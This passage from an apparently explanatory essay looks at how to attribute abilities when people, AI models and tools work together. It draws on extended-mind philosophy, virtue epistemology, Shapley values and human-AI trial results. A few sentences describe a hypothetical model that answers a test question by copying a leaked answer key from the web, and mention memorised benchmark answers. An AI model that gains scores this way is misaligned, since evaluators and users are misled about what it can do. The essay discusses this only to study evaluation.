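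Heersmink allows a grey area between embedded and extended systems instead of looking for a sharp line. The table covers six of the eight dimensions listed earlier. The middle column follows Heersmink, and the right-hand column contains suggestions for applying each dimension to a language model.

| Dimension | What varies | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | One-way, as from a road sign; two-way, as with a shopping list that one writes and later reads; reciprocal, as when each change to a draft prompts the next | Whether each prompt builds on the last reply |
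| Reliability | Whether the tool works when the person needs it | Outages, refusals and usage limits |
| Durability | Single, repeated or permanent use | How long the person has used this version of the model |
| Trust | Whether the person evaluates the information or assumes it is true | The share of outputs that the person checks |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to operate the tool | Time spent on wording prompts instead of on the task |
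| Informational transparency | How easily the person can interpret the information | Whether the person can explain the output |

Language models don't fit the first row neatly. In Heersmink's one-way cases, someone else wrote the information and the user typically cannot influence it. In his two-way and reciprocal cases, users entered the information themselves, which is one reason they trust it. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user typed, but the user did not write it. Heersmink describes a television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds treats to it. A company that updates its model can likewise change what a user relies on without the user noticing.

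The dimensions have no weights and no threshold, so an evaluator cannot use them to decide whether a frequent but sceptical user is more "extended" than an occasional but trusting one. They are more useful for describing a setup, so that another evaluator can see whether a second group of users resembles the first.

### Trust in a tool that makes mistakes

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a well-used language model fails the classical conditions, and that its user merely consults it. Their reason is that a sensible user checks the model's output, because it can be wrong even when it sounds confident, whereas Otto does not check his notebook against a map.

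Requiring automatic trust would have an odd result in the translation example. The program could be part of the mind of the translator who accepts every sentence and gets 70 passages right, but not of the careful translator who corrects its errors and gets 90 right. It would also make the mind it was part of worse at translating.

One response is to drop the condition of automatic endorsement, which is why Margondai and colleagues prefer the notion of an AI extender. Heersmink's account also allows trust that follows a conscious evaluation. His reasons for such trust include that the information agrees with what the person already believes and is easy to understand. These are poor reasons to trust a language model, because a fluent but false statement can satisfy both.

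Clark and Chalmers's own examples suggest a better response, because they list automatic endorsement as a feature of Otto's beliefs but not all their examples of extended thinking have it. A Scrabble player who shuffles the tiles in search of a word will reject most of the arrangements, yet they count the shuffling as part of the player's thought. The program's drafts could also be part of the translator's thinking, even if the translator rejects half of them, but they would not express the translator's beliefs until the translator accepted them. Evaluators who test abilities are usually interested in how someone does a task, so the relevant requirement for them is the looser one for thinking, which does not include automatic endorsement.

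In an interview quoted on the website of Downes, a writer on learning technology, Clark says that outside information becomes part of the mind when it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. Clark still expects that people will routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI. Personalisation would bring a model closer to its user on several of Heersmink's dimensions, but it would not make the model's answers true, so a careful user would still need to check them.

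### Giving the notebook to the model

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine the reverse case, in which a tool extends the language model. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions about Clark's philosophy by combining GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with a database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications. An app searches the database for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the prompt it sends to the model. The database resembles Otto's notebook because the model can use it without having learned its contents.

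The first of two problems with the comparison was redundancy. Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the model with and without the database. When they withheld the passages but told the model to impersonate Clark, some of its answers were nearly as good, presumably because its training data included Clark's work. They decided that the model's ability to answer without the database would not disqualify the database, provided that the model really used the passages it was given. Similarly, someone who could do a multiplication in their head may still do it on paper.

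Redundancy still makes attribution harder, however. As with the 60 passages that either the translator or the program could have handled, we can't tell from a correct answer whether it came from the model or the app. A question about Clark's cat was more informative, because the model answered it only when the app supplied paragraph-length passages, one of which mentioned the cat.

The second problem was agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's app searches the database before the model receives anything. The model could just as easily be called an extension of the app. The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though a model that decides for itself when to search would avoid the problem. A note attributes this view to Smart, the lead author, and adds that the three authors disagree about how much agency matters, so it would be wrong to attribute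 the verdict to Clark.

### Dana's graphic organiser

So far the choice between the two views may seem to be a matter of wording. King (2016) argued that it affects how we treat people. King's example is Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a chart for setting out the parts of a problem. She could not do these tasks without it. Vold (2018) took up the argument, which Cassinadri and Fasoli call the argument from assessment of capacities and reconstruct along these lines:

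1. On the embedded view, only what Dana's brain does is her thinking, so the more the organiser does, the less she does.
2. She therefore deserves less credit than a classmate who completes the same task unaided.
3. This is a mistake, because assistive tools help people do more, and describing Dana as less capable contributes to marginalising her.
4. The extended view treats the organiser as part of her thinking and gives her full credit.
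5. Where a view has better moral consequences, we should adopt it.
6. We should therefore adopt the extended view.

Cassinadri and Fasoli object to step 5 because its supporters have not explained why a morally preferable description should also be the correct one. They also think step 3 treats dependence on support as an inferior condition, although everyone's abilities depend on support of some kind.

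Their most useful reply for an evaluator is that the argument covers only one sort of credit. Dana needs skill to enter information in the organiser, keep it up to date and interpret it. She also deserves what they call metacognitive credit for knowing her own limits and choosing a resource that compensates for them. Both are compatible with the embedded view. Similarly, a pilot who reads a checklist does less remembering than a colleague who relies on memory, but is less likely to leave something out.

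Cassinadri and Fasoli then compare Dana with two invented classmates who have the same disability. Ava asks ChatGPT whenever she has to plan or decide something and lets it decide. Emma refuses all aids, so her brain does the most work of the three, but her results are poor. If the organiser and ChatGPT are both parts of their users' minds, Dana and Ava deserve equal credit for equal results. Cassinadri and Fasoli find this hard to accept, because ChatGPT replaces Ava's thinking while the organiser leaves much of the thinking to Dana. They do give Ava credit for recognising that she needs help.

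Cassinadri and Fasoli accept that many defenders of the extended view set conditions for integrating a tool with a mind, and complain that King and Vold do not. A defender could not use the classical conditions to argue that ChatGPT is not properly integrated with Ava's mind, because she always consults it, gets its answers easily and accepts them without question. She meets the conditions better than a student who argues with every suggestion. The difference between Ava and Dana is how much of the task each still does, and an evaluator can investigate that without deciding where either mind ends.

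### Stating the boundary

According to Cassinadri and Fasoli, the philosophers Barker and Sprevak have shown that no experiment can currently establish whether a closely coupled tool is part of a person's thinking or only affects it. For example, both views predict the translator's scores of 80 passages without the program and 90 with it, so repeating the test with more passages would not settle which is correct.

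An evaluator therefore has to choose a boundary and justify it by the purpose of the test. An agency that will supply the program with every job needs to know how well translator and program perform together, so it can reasonably treat them as one system. A hospital whose translators must keep working when the network fails needs a score for the person alone. Both theories of mind allow either boundary, but the hospital would be wrong to rely on the agency's score.

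The evaluator should also publish the boundary with the score. If the evaluator reports only that "this translator can get 90 passages right", readers have to guess whether the program was included. With "this translator, after six months with this version of the program and free to correct its output, got 90 passages right", readers can see what they would have to provide to expect the same result.

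## What makes an ability belong to one component

Even when a report states which components took part in a test, the ability tested may belong to only one of them. A pianist giving a recital on a hired piano needs the piano, but the ability to play Schubert is clearly hers. It is harder to say whether a model that uses a calculator can multiply, or whose ability it is when a doctor and an AI reach the right diagnosis together.

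### Ability and opportunity

A pianist in an airport without a piano can't play, but she hasn't forgotten how. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, she still has the general ability to play and lacks only the specific ability to play there and then, because she has no opportunity.

An evaluator who takes away a tool can easily mistake a missing opportunity for a missing ability. Suppose a model's score on a bookkeeping test falls to zero when the evaluator disconnects its spreadsheet program. The model may still be able to do bookkeeping with a spreadsheet, just as a pianist without a piano still knows how to play, or it may never have had that ability. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by testing the model with the spreadsheet program connected.

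This test gives the person too much credit when the tool does more than a piano, which leaves every note to the player. A ten-year-old with a calculator can find the square root of 7,921 without knowing what a square root is, because the calculator does all of the arithmetic once someone has pressed the keys. So if a score recovers when the tool is returned, the evaluator still has to work out how much of the task the tool is doing.

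### Powers that depend on the surroundings

Inanimate things have properties similar to abilities, which philosophers call dispositions. For example, a glass is fragile and a copper wire conducts electricity. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which defends the view that intelligence can extend beyond the individual, starts from a simple definition, on which a system S is disposed to respond R to a stimulus C if and only if S would respond R if it underwent C. The definition leaves open whether S's surroundings may help to make this true.

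A key's power to open a door seems to depend on more than the key. If a locksmith changes the lock on a front door, the old key loses its power to open that door, even though the key is unchanged. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick concluded in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, which means that a thing can gain or lose them through changes elsewhere. Others, including David Lewis, hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, and Park defends that position against McKitrick's examples. Defenders of this position could say that the key keeps its power to open any lock of a certain pattern, and that the front door no longer has such a lock.

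An evaluator can use either description but must not confuse them. The claim that a key "opens the front door" has to be retested whenever someone changes the lock, while the claim that it "opens locks of this pattern" has to be retested only when the key wears down. Benchmark scores are usually claims of the first kind. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's higher score on SWE-bench Pro reflects an ability the model has in Claude Code but not in the standard scaffold, so it can lose that ability without any change to the model itself.

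*Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* says that the thing to which we ascribe a capacity need not contain the whole mechanism behind it. People expect it to, but in extended cognition it doesn't. If that is right, finding where the work takes place does not settle which component has the ability. For example, tracing a multiplication to a chip in the calculator does not yet show that the ability to multiply isn't the user's.

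### What a model does when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply a conditional of this kind to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". They first fix a test for the capability, with a range of questions and a standard of success. The model has the capability if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Trying in this sense doesn't require the model to have wishes or intentions.

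One suggested test of whether an output is directed at a task is to vary the input. Suppose a model answers "57" to 23 + 34. If its output is directed at adding, it should change when 34 becomes 35 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything will still give that answer when the numbers change. A model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but it will probably give a different answer after a harmless rewording. Both are right by coincidence, as is a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers, and the evaluator should discard such outputs before calculating how often the model succeeds. The remaining evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

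Attributing an ability to one component then depends on what counts as a background condition. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of text fragments and gives every possible next fragment a score. The prompt, the method for choosing a fragment, any content filter and any retrieval system are all background. To test for a general ability, the evaluator may vary any of these to find the conditions that suit the model best. A fair comparison of two models may require different prompts for each. To test for an ability in a particular product, the evaluator holds fixed whatever the product's users can't change. If a product's filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but lose the ability to do so in that product.

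This freedom causes trouble once tools are involved. If a calculator may be among the background conditions, a model that only copies numbers into it and copies the result back will pass. Its answers change with the numbers, stay the same under rewording and are reliably correct, so it counts as able to multiply. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by holding that a feature present in every evaluation of a model may count as part of the model, and that very complex scaffolding creates a new model. On this reading, a new model that includes the calculator does the multiplying. But they regard the choice of boundary as largely conventional, and they leave the question of what a user can do with a model for separate work. Their analysis is therefore good at discarding lucky successes, but it provides no method for assigning a genuine success to one of several parts.

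### Credit for a success

Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge in terms of a person's intellectual abilities, ask what accounts for a success. For example, a poor archer named Franz might hit a boar only because a strong wind blew his arrow back on course. Franz took the shot, but his skill does not explain the hit. According to the philosopher John Greco and others, a true belief is knowledge only if the believer deserves credit for getting it right, as a skilled archer deserves credit for a hit.

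Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, reads Greco as requiring that the person's abilities be the most salient cause of the success, not just a necessary one. An example from Roderick Chisholm shows why. Someone sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a rock. The person needed their eyesight to form the belief, but their eyesight does not explain why the belief is true.

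The philosopher Duncan Pritchard discusses two cases in which a person is reliably right, but not through his own ability. Temp finds out the temperature of a room from a thermometer that, unknown to him, is broken and fluctuates at random. He is always right because a hidden helper adjusts the heating to match the reading. The helper accounts for his success, much as a grader who secretly rewrote the answer key to fit a model's output would account for the model's perfect score. Alvin has a brain lesion that reliably causes him to form a true belief, but this process is unrelated to how he otherwise thinks. He deserves no more credit than Temp, even though the lesion is inside his head. Pritchard concludes that a process must be properly integrated with the rest of a person's thinking before the person deserves credit for its results. A notebook can meet this condition even though Alvin's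 lesion does not.

Vaesen objects to the credit theory with an example involving ordinary, well-designed equipment. Sissi inspects luggage on an X-ray screen. Illegal objects are so rare that inspectors lose concentration, and Vaesen cites a drop of almost 50 per cent in their performance after half an hour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, her airport introduces scanners that occasionally add a false image of an illegal object. When she clicks on one, a message appears identifying it as a test. If no message appears, the threat is real. One day she spots a bomb that she would have missed on the old scanner, and she knows that it is there. But her own faculties are the same as before, and it was her supervisor, who helped design the new system, who made her more reliable. Vaesen concludes that she has knowledge without deserving credit for it, and that the credit theory is therefore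 false.

One reply is that Sissi deserves part of the credit, and that this is enough for knowledge. Vaesen answers that this drops the salience requirement, so the theory can no longer exclude the person who saw the dog. Vaesen would accept the weaker claim that whenever someone has knowledge, their abilities are an important part of what explains it, but this claim no longer defines knowledge. Another reply treats the scanner as part of Sissi, as the extended view might, so that her extended abilities explain her success. Vaesen leaves that option open. Kelp (2011) argues in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology* that cases like these pose no new problem and that several existing versions of the theory can deal with them.

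The disagreement looks less deep if we consider Vaesen's comparison. He keeps Sissi and changes the scanner, so the scanner makes the difference. If we instead keep the new scanner and replace Sissi with someone who has poor eyesight and misses the bomb, Sissi makes the difference. Neither comparison is correct because of the event itself. An airport needs Vaesen's comparison to choose scanners and the other to hire inspectors. An evaluator who reports that a model "explains" a result should therefore state which alternative they compared it with.

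### Effects with a technology and effects of it

If the airport went back to the old scanners, Sissi would presumably start missing bombs again. Education researchers have terms for whether an improvement stays with the person. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguish effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist using a metronome, who may keep better time only while it ticks or may have become better at keeping time.

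In the earlier translation example, the effect with the program is the 10 extra passages, which is a fact about the translator and the program as a pair. The effect of the program is the 6 extra passages that the translator keeps afterwards, or the loss of 6 for the translator who came to depend on it. Neither philosophical view of extension disputes that this second effect is a change in the translator's own ability.

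That effect is also not a fixed property of the program. Salomon and colleagues argue that both effects depend on mindful engagement. Salomon adds in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* that effects with a computer depend greatly on the setting and the user's goals. So a vendor who advertises that a program "adds ten passages" is describing what happened with certain users.

### Four rules

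None of these papers gives a general rule for assigning an ability to one component of a combined setup, but their arguments suggest four candidates. The rules, invented cases and verdicts below are a proposal that the papers' authors might well dispute. In the table, v(c, r) is how often component c succeeds together with the rest of the setup, r.

| Rule | The ability belongs to c if | What the evaluator does | Result that supports it |
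|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The setup fails without c | Removes c | v(∅, r) is far below v(c, r) |
| Sufficiency | c succeeds without the rest | Removes the rest | v(c, ∅) is about equal to v(c, r) |
| Control | c chooses, directs and corrects the rest | Examines c's decisions and plants errors in the rest | c notices the errors and repairs them |
| Substitution | Ordinary substitutes for the rest would serve as well | Replaces the rest with ordinary equivalents, r′ | v(c, r′) is about equal to v(c, r) |

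The symbol ∅ stands for a minimal setup rather than nothing, because even a bare model needs a prompt and some method for choosing its next word. Anyone who uses the sufficiency rule has to state what that minimum is. "Ordinary" means readily available where people will rely on the result.

Control is the hardest of the four to measure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a useful technique, developed for models that handle images as well as text. It divides a task into steps and measures success at one step under three conditions: with the earlier steps left alone (natural capability), with correct results supplied for those steps (intrinsic capability), and with false results supplied (resilience capability). A low resilience score suggests that the model doesn't catch errors in what it receives. The same manipulation works on a tool's output or on the advice that an AI gives to a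 person.

### A calculator and an answer key

Suppose a small language model can't reliably multiply large numbers. When asked for 4,817,263 × 9,240,518, it sends the numbers to a calculator and reports the correct product. Under the necessity rule, the ability belongs to the model because the calculator would compute nothing without it, but the calculator is just as necessary. Under the sufficiency rule, the ability doesn't belong to the model unless the calculator counts as part of it, because the model can't reliably multiply such numbers alone. Under the substitution rule, the ability belongs to the model because any other calculator would have worked.

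Under the control rule, the answer is more qualified. The model recognised that it needed a product, chose the tool and entered the numbers. An evaluator could test whether it also corrects the tool by making the calculator return false products. The true product must end in 4 and be roughly 44.5 trillion, so a model that checked the last digit and the size would catch many errors. A model that copied down whatever the calculator returned would be directing it without correcting it. Either way, the most useful finding to report is that the model can get products right with a calculator but not without one.

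Now suppose the same model is given a difficult chemistry question from a test. It searches the web, finds a page with the test's answer key, and copies the answer. (Evaluators have found comparable leaks in real tests.) The model is again necessary but insufficient. It also has considerable control, because it wrote the query, rejected irrelevant pages and chose the useful one. The three rules therefore give the same verdicts as they did for the calculator, yet few people would conclude that the model can do chemistry.

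The substitution rule separates the two cases if the evaluator replaces the page with the answer key, which is the unusual component. If an ordinary chemistry reference takes its place, the model fails. Replacing the search engine shows nothing, because a different one would probably find the same answer key. Harding and Sharadin's test leads to the same conclusion. If the evaluator changes a quantity in the question, a model that was doing chemistry will change its answer, while one that was copying will give the old answer or none. The model has shown that it can find things on the web, which is a real ability but not the one under test.

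### A doctor and a pile of drafts

A doctor sees 100 patients with the help of an AI and accepts every diagnosis it proposes. Working alone, the AI would diagnose 85 of them correctly and the doctor 75, including 65 that both would get right. Together they diagnose 85 correctly, the same number as the AI alone.

The AI is sufficient for all 85 successes but necessary for only 20, because the doctor could have diagnosed the other 65. The control rule doesn't assign the ability to the AI, because the AI doesn't choose, direct or correct the doctor. Nor does it assign the ability to the doctor, who formally has the final say but would also sign false diagnoses planted by an evaluator. Nobody in this setup catches errors, so the AI's mistakes stand for 10 patients whom the doctor alone would have diagnosed correctly. The substitution rule assigns the ability to the AI, as long as the replacement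 doctor is equally compliant. A more independent doctor might correctly diagnose some of those 10 patients or overrule the AI when it was right, so an evaluator would need to know how ordinary doctors treat its advice.

The last case is a person who needs a wedding speech, can't write one, and asks an AI for twenty drafts. Suppose that each draft has a 5 per cent chance of being good, independently of the others, and that the person always recognises a good one. The chance that there is at least one good draft among the twenty is

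1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Picking therefore raises the success rate from 5 per cent, for a random draft, to 64 per cent. The AI is necessary, since it wrote every word of the winning speech, but it is not sufficient, since it also wrote the bad drafts and someone else had to find the good one. The control rule only weakly favours the person, who chose among the drafts but did not direct or correct any of them.

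Under the substitution rule, how much of the ability belongs to the AI depends on how rare the skill of picking a draft is. If most wedding guests would pick the same draft, the ability is largely the AI's. If the twenty drafts were attempts at a machine-checkable proof, a proof checker could do the picking, and an AI that succeeded once in twenty attempts could fairly be said to prove the theorem with an ordinary tool. But if they were drafts of a complicated contract, perhaps only a specialist could tell which one was sound, and the AI's success would then depend on someone most of its users don't have.

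| Does the ability belong to the AI? | Necessity | Sufficiency | Control | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying with a calculator | Yes | No | Yes, if it also catches errors | Yes |
| Answering from a leaked answer key | Yes | No | Largely | No |
| Diagnosing for a doctor who always agrees | In 20 of 85 successes | Yes | No | Yes, with an equally compliant doctor |
| Writing twenty drafts for a person to choose from | Yes | No | No | Only if ordinary people pick as well |

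### Matching the rule to the question

The necessity rule suits a clinic that wants to know what it would lose in an outage. It also suits a government deciding whether to keep a model away from would-be bioterrorists, because withholding the model achieves little if they could succeed without it. The rule is a poor guide to skill, because it also assigns the ability to the electricity supply, which the system needs to run.

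The sufficiency rule is useful for judging whether an AI can work unattended. Klarna, for instance, needed to test its chatbot on every kind of request with nobody to step in. The rule is of little use for an AI meant to work with people. The speechwriting AI can complete almost no task on its own, but its user would be worse off without it.

Control matters most when deciding whom to train, promote or hold responsible. Examining control reveals that the doctor's signature provides no protection, which neither the joint score nor the AI's own score would show. But responsibility can't depend on control alone. A thermometer controls nothing, yet Vaesen notes that people tend to blame the manufacturer when it is wrong and forget about the manufacturer when it is right. Controlling a source is also different from mastering its subject. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or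 what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* cites Sabinus, a rich Roman whom Seneca mocked for buying slaves who had memorised Homer and Hesiod and then considering himself learned. Sabinus chose the slaves and told them when to recite, much as the model chose the web page.

Substitution is the best rule for deciding whether a result will carry over to another setting, and so for most comparisons between models. It explains why the recital belongs to the pianist, because another decent piano would have served as well. Its weakness is that what counts as an ordinary replacement varies by place and changes over time. A calculator was not ordinary in 1900, and a specialist who can pick out a sound contract is ordinary in a large law firm but not in a village.

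Combining the four rules into a single stricter or looser one doesn't separate the cases. If an ability had to satisfy all four rules, none of the four cases would qualify, not even multiplying with a calculator. If satisfying any one rule were enough, all four cases would qualify, including the copied chemistry answer. Weighting the rules differently doesn't help in general either, because the right weights depend on the decision. The hospital that employs the compliant doctor may need to know both that the AI could have made the 85 correct diagnoses alone and that nobody was checking the other 15. A single answer about who has the ability would leave out one of these facts.

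## Human alone, AI alone, and both together

The doctor who accepts every diagnosis was easy to judge because the example gave scores for the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. Published evaluations often leave one of these out. An evaluator who has all three can calculate how much the person gains from the AI and whether the pair beats its stronger member. The evaluator can also divide the joint score between the person and the AI, but the resulting shares are easy to misuse.

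### Uplift, synergy and interaction

The person scores v(H) alone, the AI scores v(A) alone, and the two score v(HA) together. The score with neither, v(∅), is usually zero, though it would be about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options because of guessing. Suppose that out of 100 problems the person alone solves 50, the AI alone solves 70, the two together solve 80, and v(∅) is zero.

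| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | v(HA) − v(H) | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Synergy | v(HA) − max(v(H), v(A)) | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| Interaction | v(HA) − v(H) − v(A) + v(∅) | 80 − 50 − 70 + 0 = −40 |

Uplift matters to anyone who will keep the person regardless, such as a clinic whose doctors must by law make the diagnosis. It is also the usual measure in trials of dangerous tasks and of software work. Synergy matters to anyone who could let the AI do the job alone. With only a few test problems, estimates of synergy tend to be slightly too low, because the formula subtracts the higher of the two solo scores and luck helps decide which is higher.

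The interaction is harder to interpret, because it can be negative even when the person and the AI don't get in each other's way. Here their solo scores add up to 120 on a test with only 100 problems, so even a pair that solved everything would have an interaction of −20. If the pair solves exactly the problems that at least one of them can solve alone, the interaction is minus the number that both can solve alone, which here gives −40. The interaction becomes positive when the two need each other to succeed. If a novice alone succeeded in growing cells in 5 of 100 attempts, a language model alone in none, and the novice with the model in 40, the interaction would be +35.

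### Dividing the credit

None of these measures divides the 80 solved problems between the person and the AI. The usual way to do this is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that produce something together and have to share it. A member's share is the change in the score when that member joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

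With two members there are only two orders:

| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then AI | 50 | 30 |
| AI, then person | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 30 | 50 |

The shares of 30 and 50 add up to the joint score of 80, as Shapley values always do when the score with nobody present is zero. For a larger group N, the share of member i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

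where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds to that subset. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S have already joined when i arrives, if every order is equally likely.

With two members, each share is the solo score plus half the interaction, which gives 50 − 20 = 30 for the person and 70 − 20 = 50 for the AI. The method therefore splits credit equally for problems that both could have solved alone. In the opening translation example, it would credit each side with 30 of the 60 shared passages, for a total of 50 for the translator and 40 for the program. This equal split is a fairness rule and does not describe who actually translated the passages.

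The obvious alternative is the necessity rule, which credits each member only with what the pair loses without it. The program then gets credit for 10 passages and the translator for 20, but neither gets credit for the 60 they share. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls this "mutual masking" in the case of several attempts by one language model at the same problem. When two attempts follow the same line of reasoning, removing either one changes little, so they hide each other's value.

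Now suppose that the pair solves only 65 problems, because the person sometimes overrules the AI when it is right. The solo scores are still 50 and 70, so uplift is 15, synergy is −5 and the interaction is −55. If the person joins first, the person adds 50 and the AI adds 15. If the AI joins first, it adds 70 and the person adds −5. The shares are

person: (50 − 5) / 2 = 22.5
AI: (70 + 15) / 2 = 42.5.

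Adding the person to the AI lowers the result by 5 problems, yet the person receives a share of 22.5. The share is positive because one of the two orders starts with the person alone, when any help is better than none. An employer who took a positive share as a reason to include someone would make the result worse. An employer who already has the AI should look only at the loss of 5, and one who already has the person, and cannot or will not replace them, should look only at the gain of 15 from adding the AI.

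The share also doesn't measure ability. The person solves 50 problems alone in both versions of the example, but their share falls from 30 to 22.5. It would also change if somebody else improved the AI. If the AI solved 90 problems with or without the person, the person's share would be (50 + 0) / 2 = 25. Shapley values are suited to dividing something, such as a bonus, among people who agree that equal contributions deserve equal parts.

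### Shares for the parts of an AI workflow

To calculate Shapley values, an evaluator must be able to test every subset of the setup's members. Two members require four scores (including one with neither present), four require 16, and ten require 1,024. Some subsets may also make no sense. For example, a module that reviews an agent's failures has nothing to review if no other module has attempted the task.

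Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, avoid this by replacing modules instead of removing them. Their framework, CapaBench, also known as ShapleyFlow, divides an agent's work among four modules. Planning breaks an instruction into subtasks, reasoning works out what to do next, action turns the decision into an operation, and reflection looks at what went wrong. In the baseline, a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, runs all four. The evaluator tests all 16 ways of assigning the modules to either this model or the model under test, then calculates each module's Shapley value from the success rates. The more than 1,500 tasks include online shopping, ordering flight tickets, proving theorems and controlling a robot.

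When this framework treats a module as "absent", the small model still runs it. The four shares therefore add up to the improvement over an agent run entirely by the small model, not to the whole success rate. If the small model plans almost as well as the model under test, planning gets a share near zero, even on tasks that no agent could complete without a plan. Replacing the small model with a different default would also change the shares.

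Yang and colleagues report that modules with high Shapley values consistently raise success when developers combine them. This finding is about their tasks and models. The formula does not guarantee it, as the example of the person with a share of 22.5 showed. Anyone who has run all 16 combinations can also look up which one did best. The shares might be more useful for predicting how untested combinations would perform, such as one model's planning with another's reasoning.

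### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether people and AI systems achieve synergy in practice, using experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone and both together. It draws 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scales, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

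On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (uplift, g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy, g = −0.23). The effects varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular product.

When people outperformed the AI, the human-AI combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from one study that used the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI systems for both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the uplift and synergy calculated from those percentages.

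| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

The hotel task has the larger uplift but negative synergy, so a study that reported only uplift would make it look like the better use of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this judgement would matter in nearly all of them.

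Synergy also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Synergy was negative (g = −0.27) when participants chose from a fixed set of options and positive (g = 0.19) when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The positive estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with zero. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance.

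Few of these experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative systems, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and will add new studies as they appear. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
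|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Both together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Both together, compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

Of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis, only 171 (about 9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most research on people who use generative AI therefore can't show whether the AI would have done better alone than with the person. The 171 may also be unrepresentative, since researchers probably test the AI alone more often on tasks it can finish alone.

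In the newer studies, uplift and synergy were both higher when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the earlier guess about creative work, but *AutoAnalysis* treats it as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Trials that report all three conditions

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those in the AI group first answered alone, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answer. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2 per cent of answers from the group without AI and 57.5 per cent of final answers from the AI group. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent. Uplift was therefore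 about 20 percentage points and synergy about −20.

The trial also recorded how the 20 points were lost. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. A wrong suggestion made only one of the 69 initially right answers wrong. These doctors were too reluctant to change their minds, unlike the invented doctor who accepts everything. If we count "neither" as zero, the doctors' Shapley value is still positive, at (37.2 − 19.6) / 2 = 8.8 points, even though their involvement lowered GPT-5's result by 19.6 points.

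In such a design, the measured uplift depends on the choice of baseline. Before seeing any suggestion, the AI group put the right diagnosis in its top three in only 25.4 per cent of answers, compared with 37.2 per cent for the group without AI. The participants may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. Comparing the AI group's final answers with its own first answers would have given an uplift of 32 percentage points instead of 20.

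A different workflow narrowed the gap. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI first made independent assessments, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score. Clinicians thus did a good deal better with the AI, but there is no sign that their involvement improved on the AI's performance alone.

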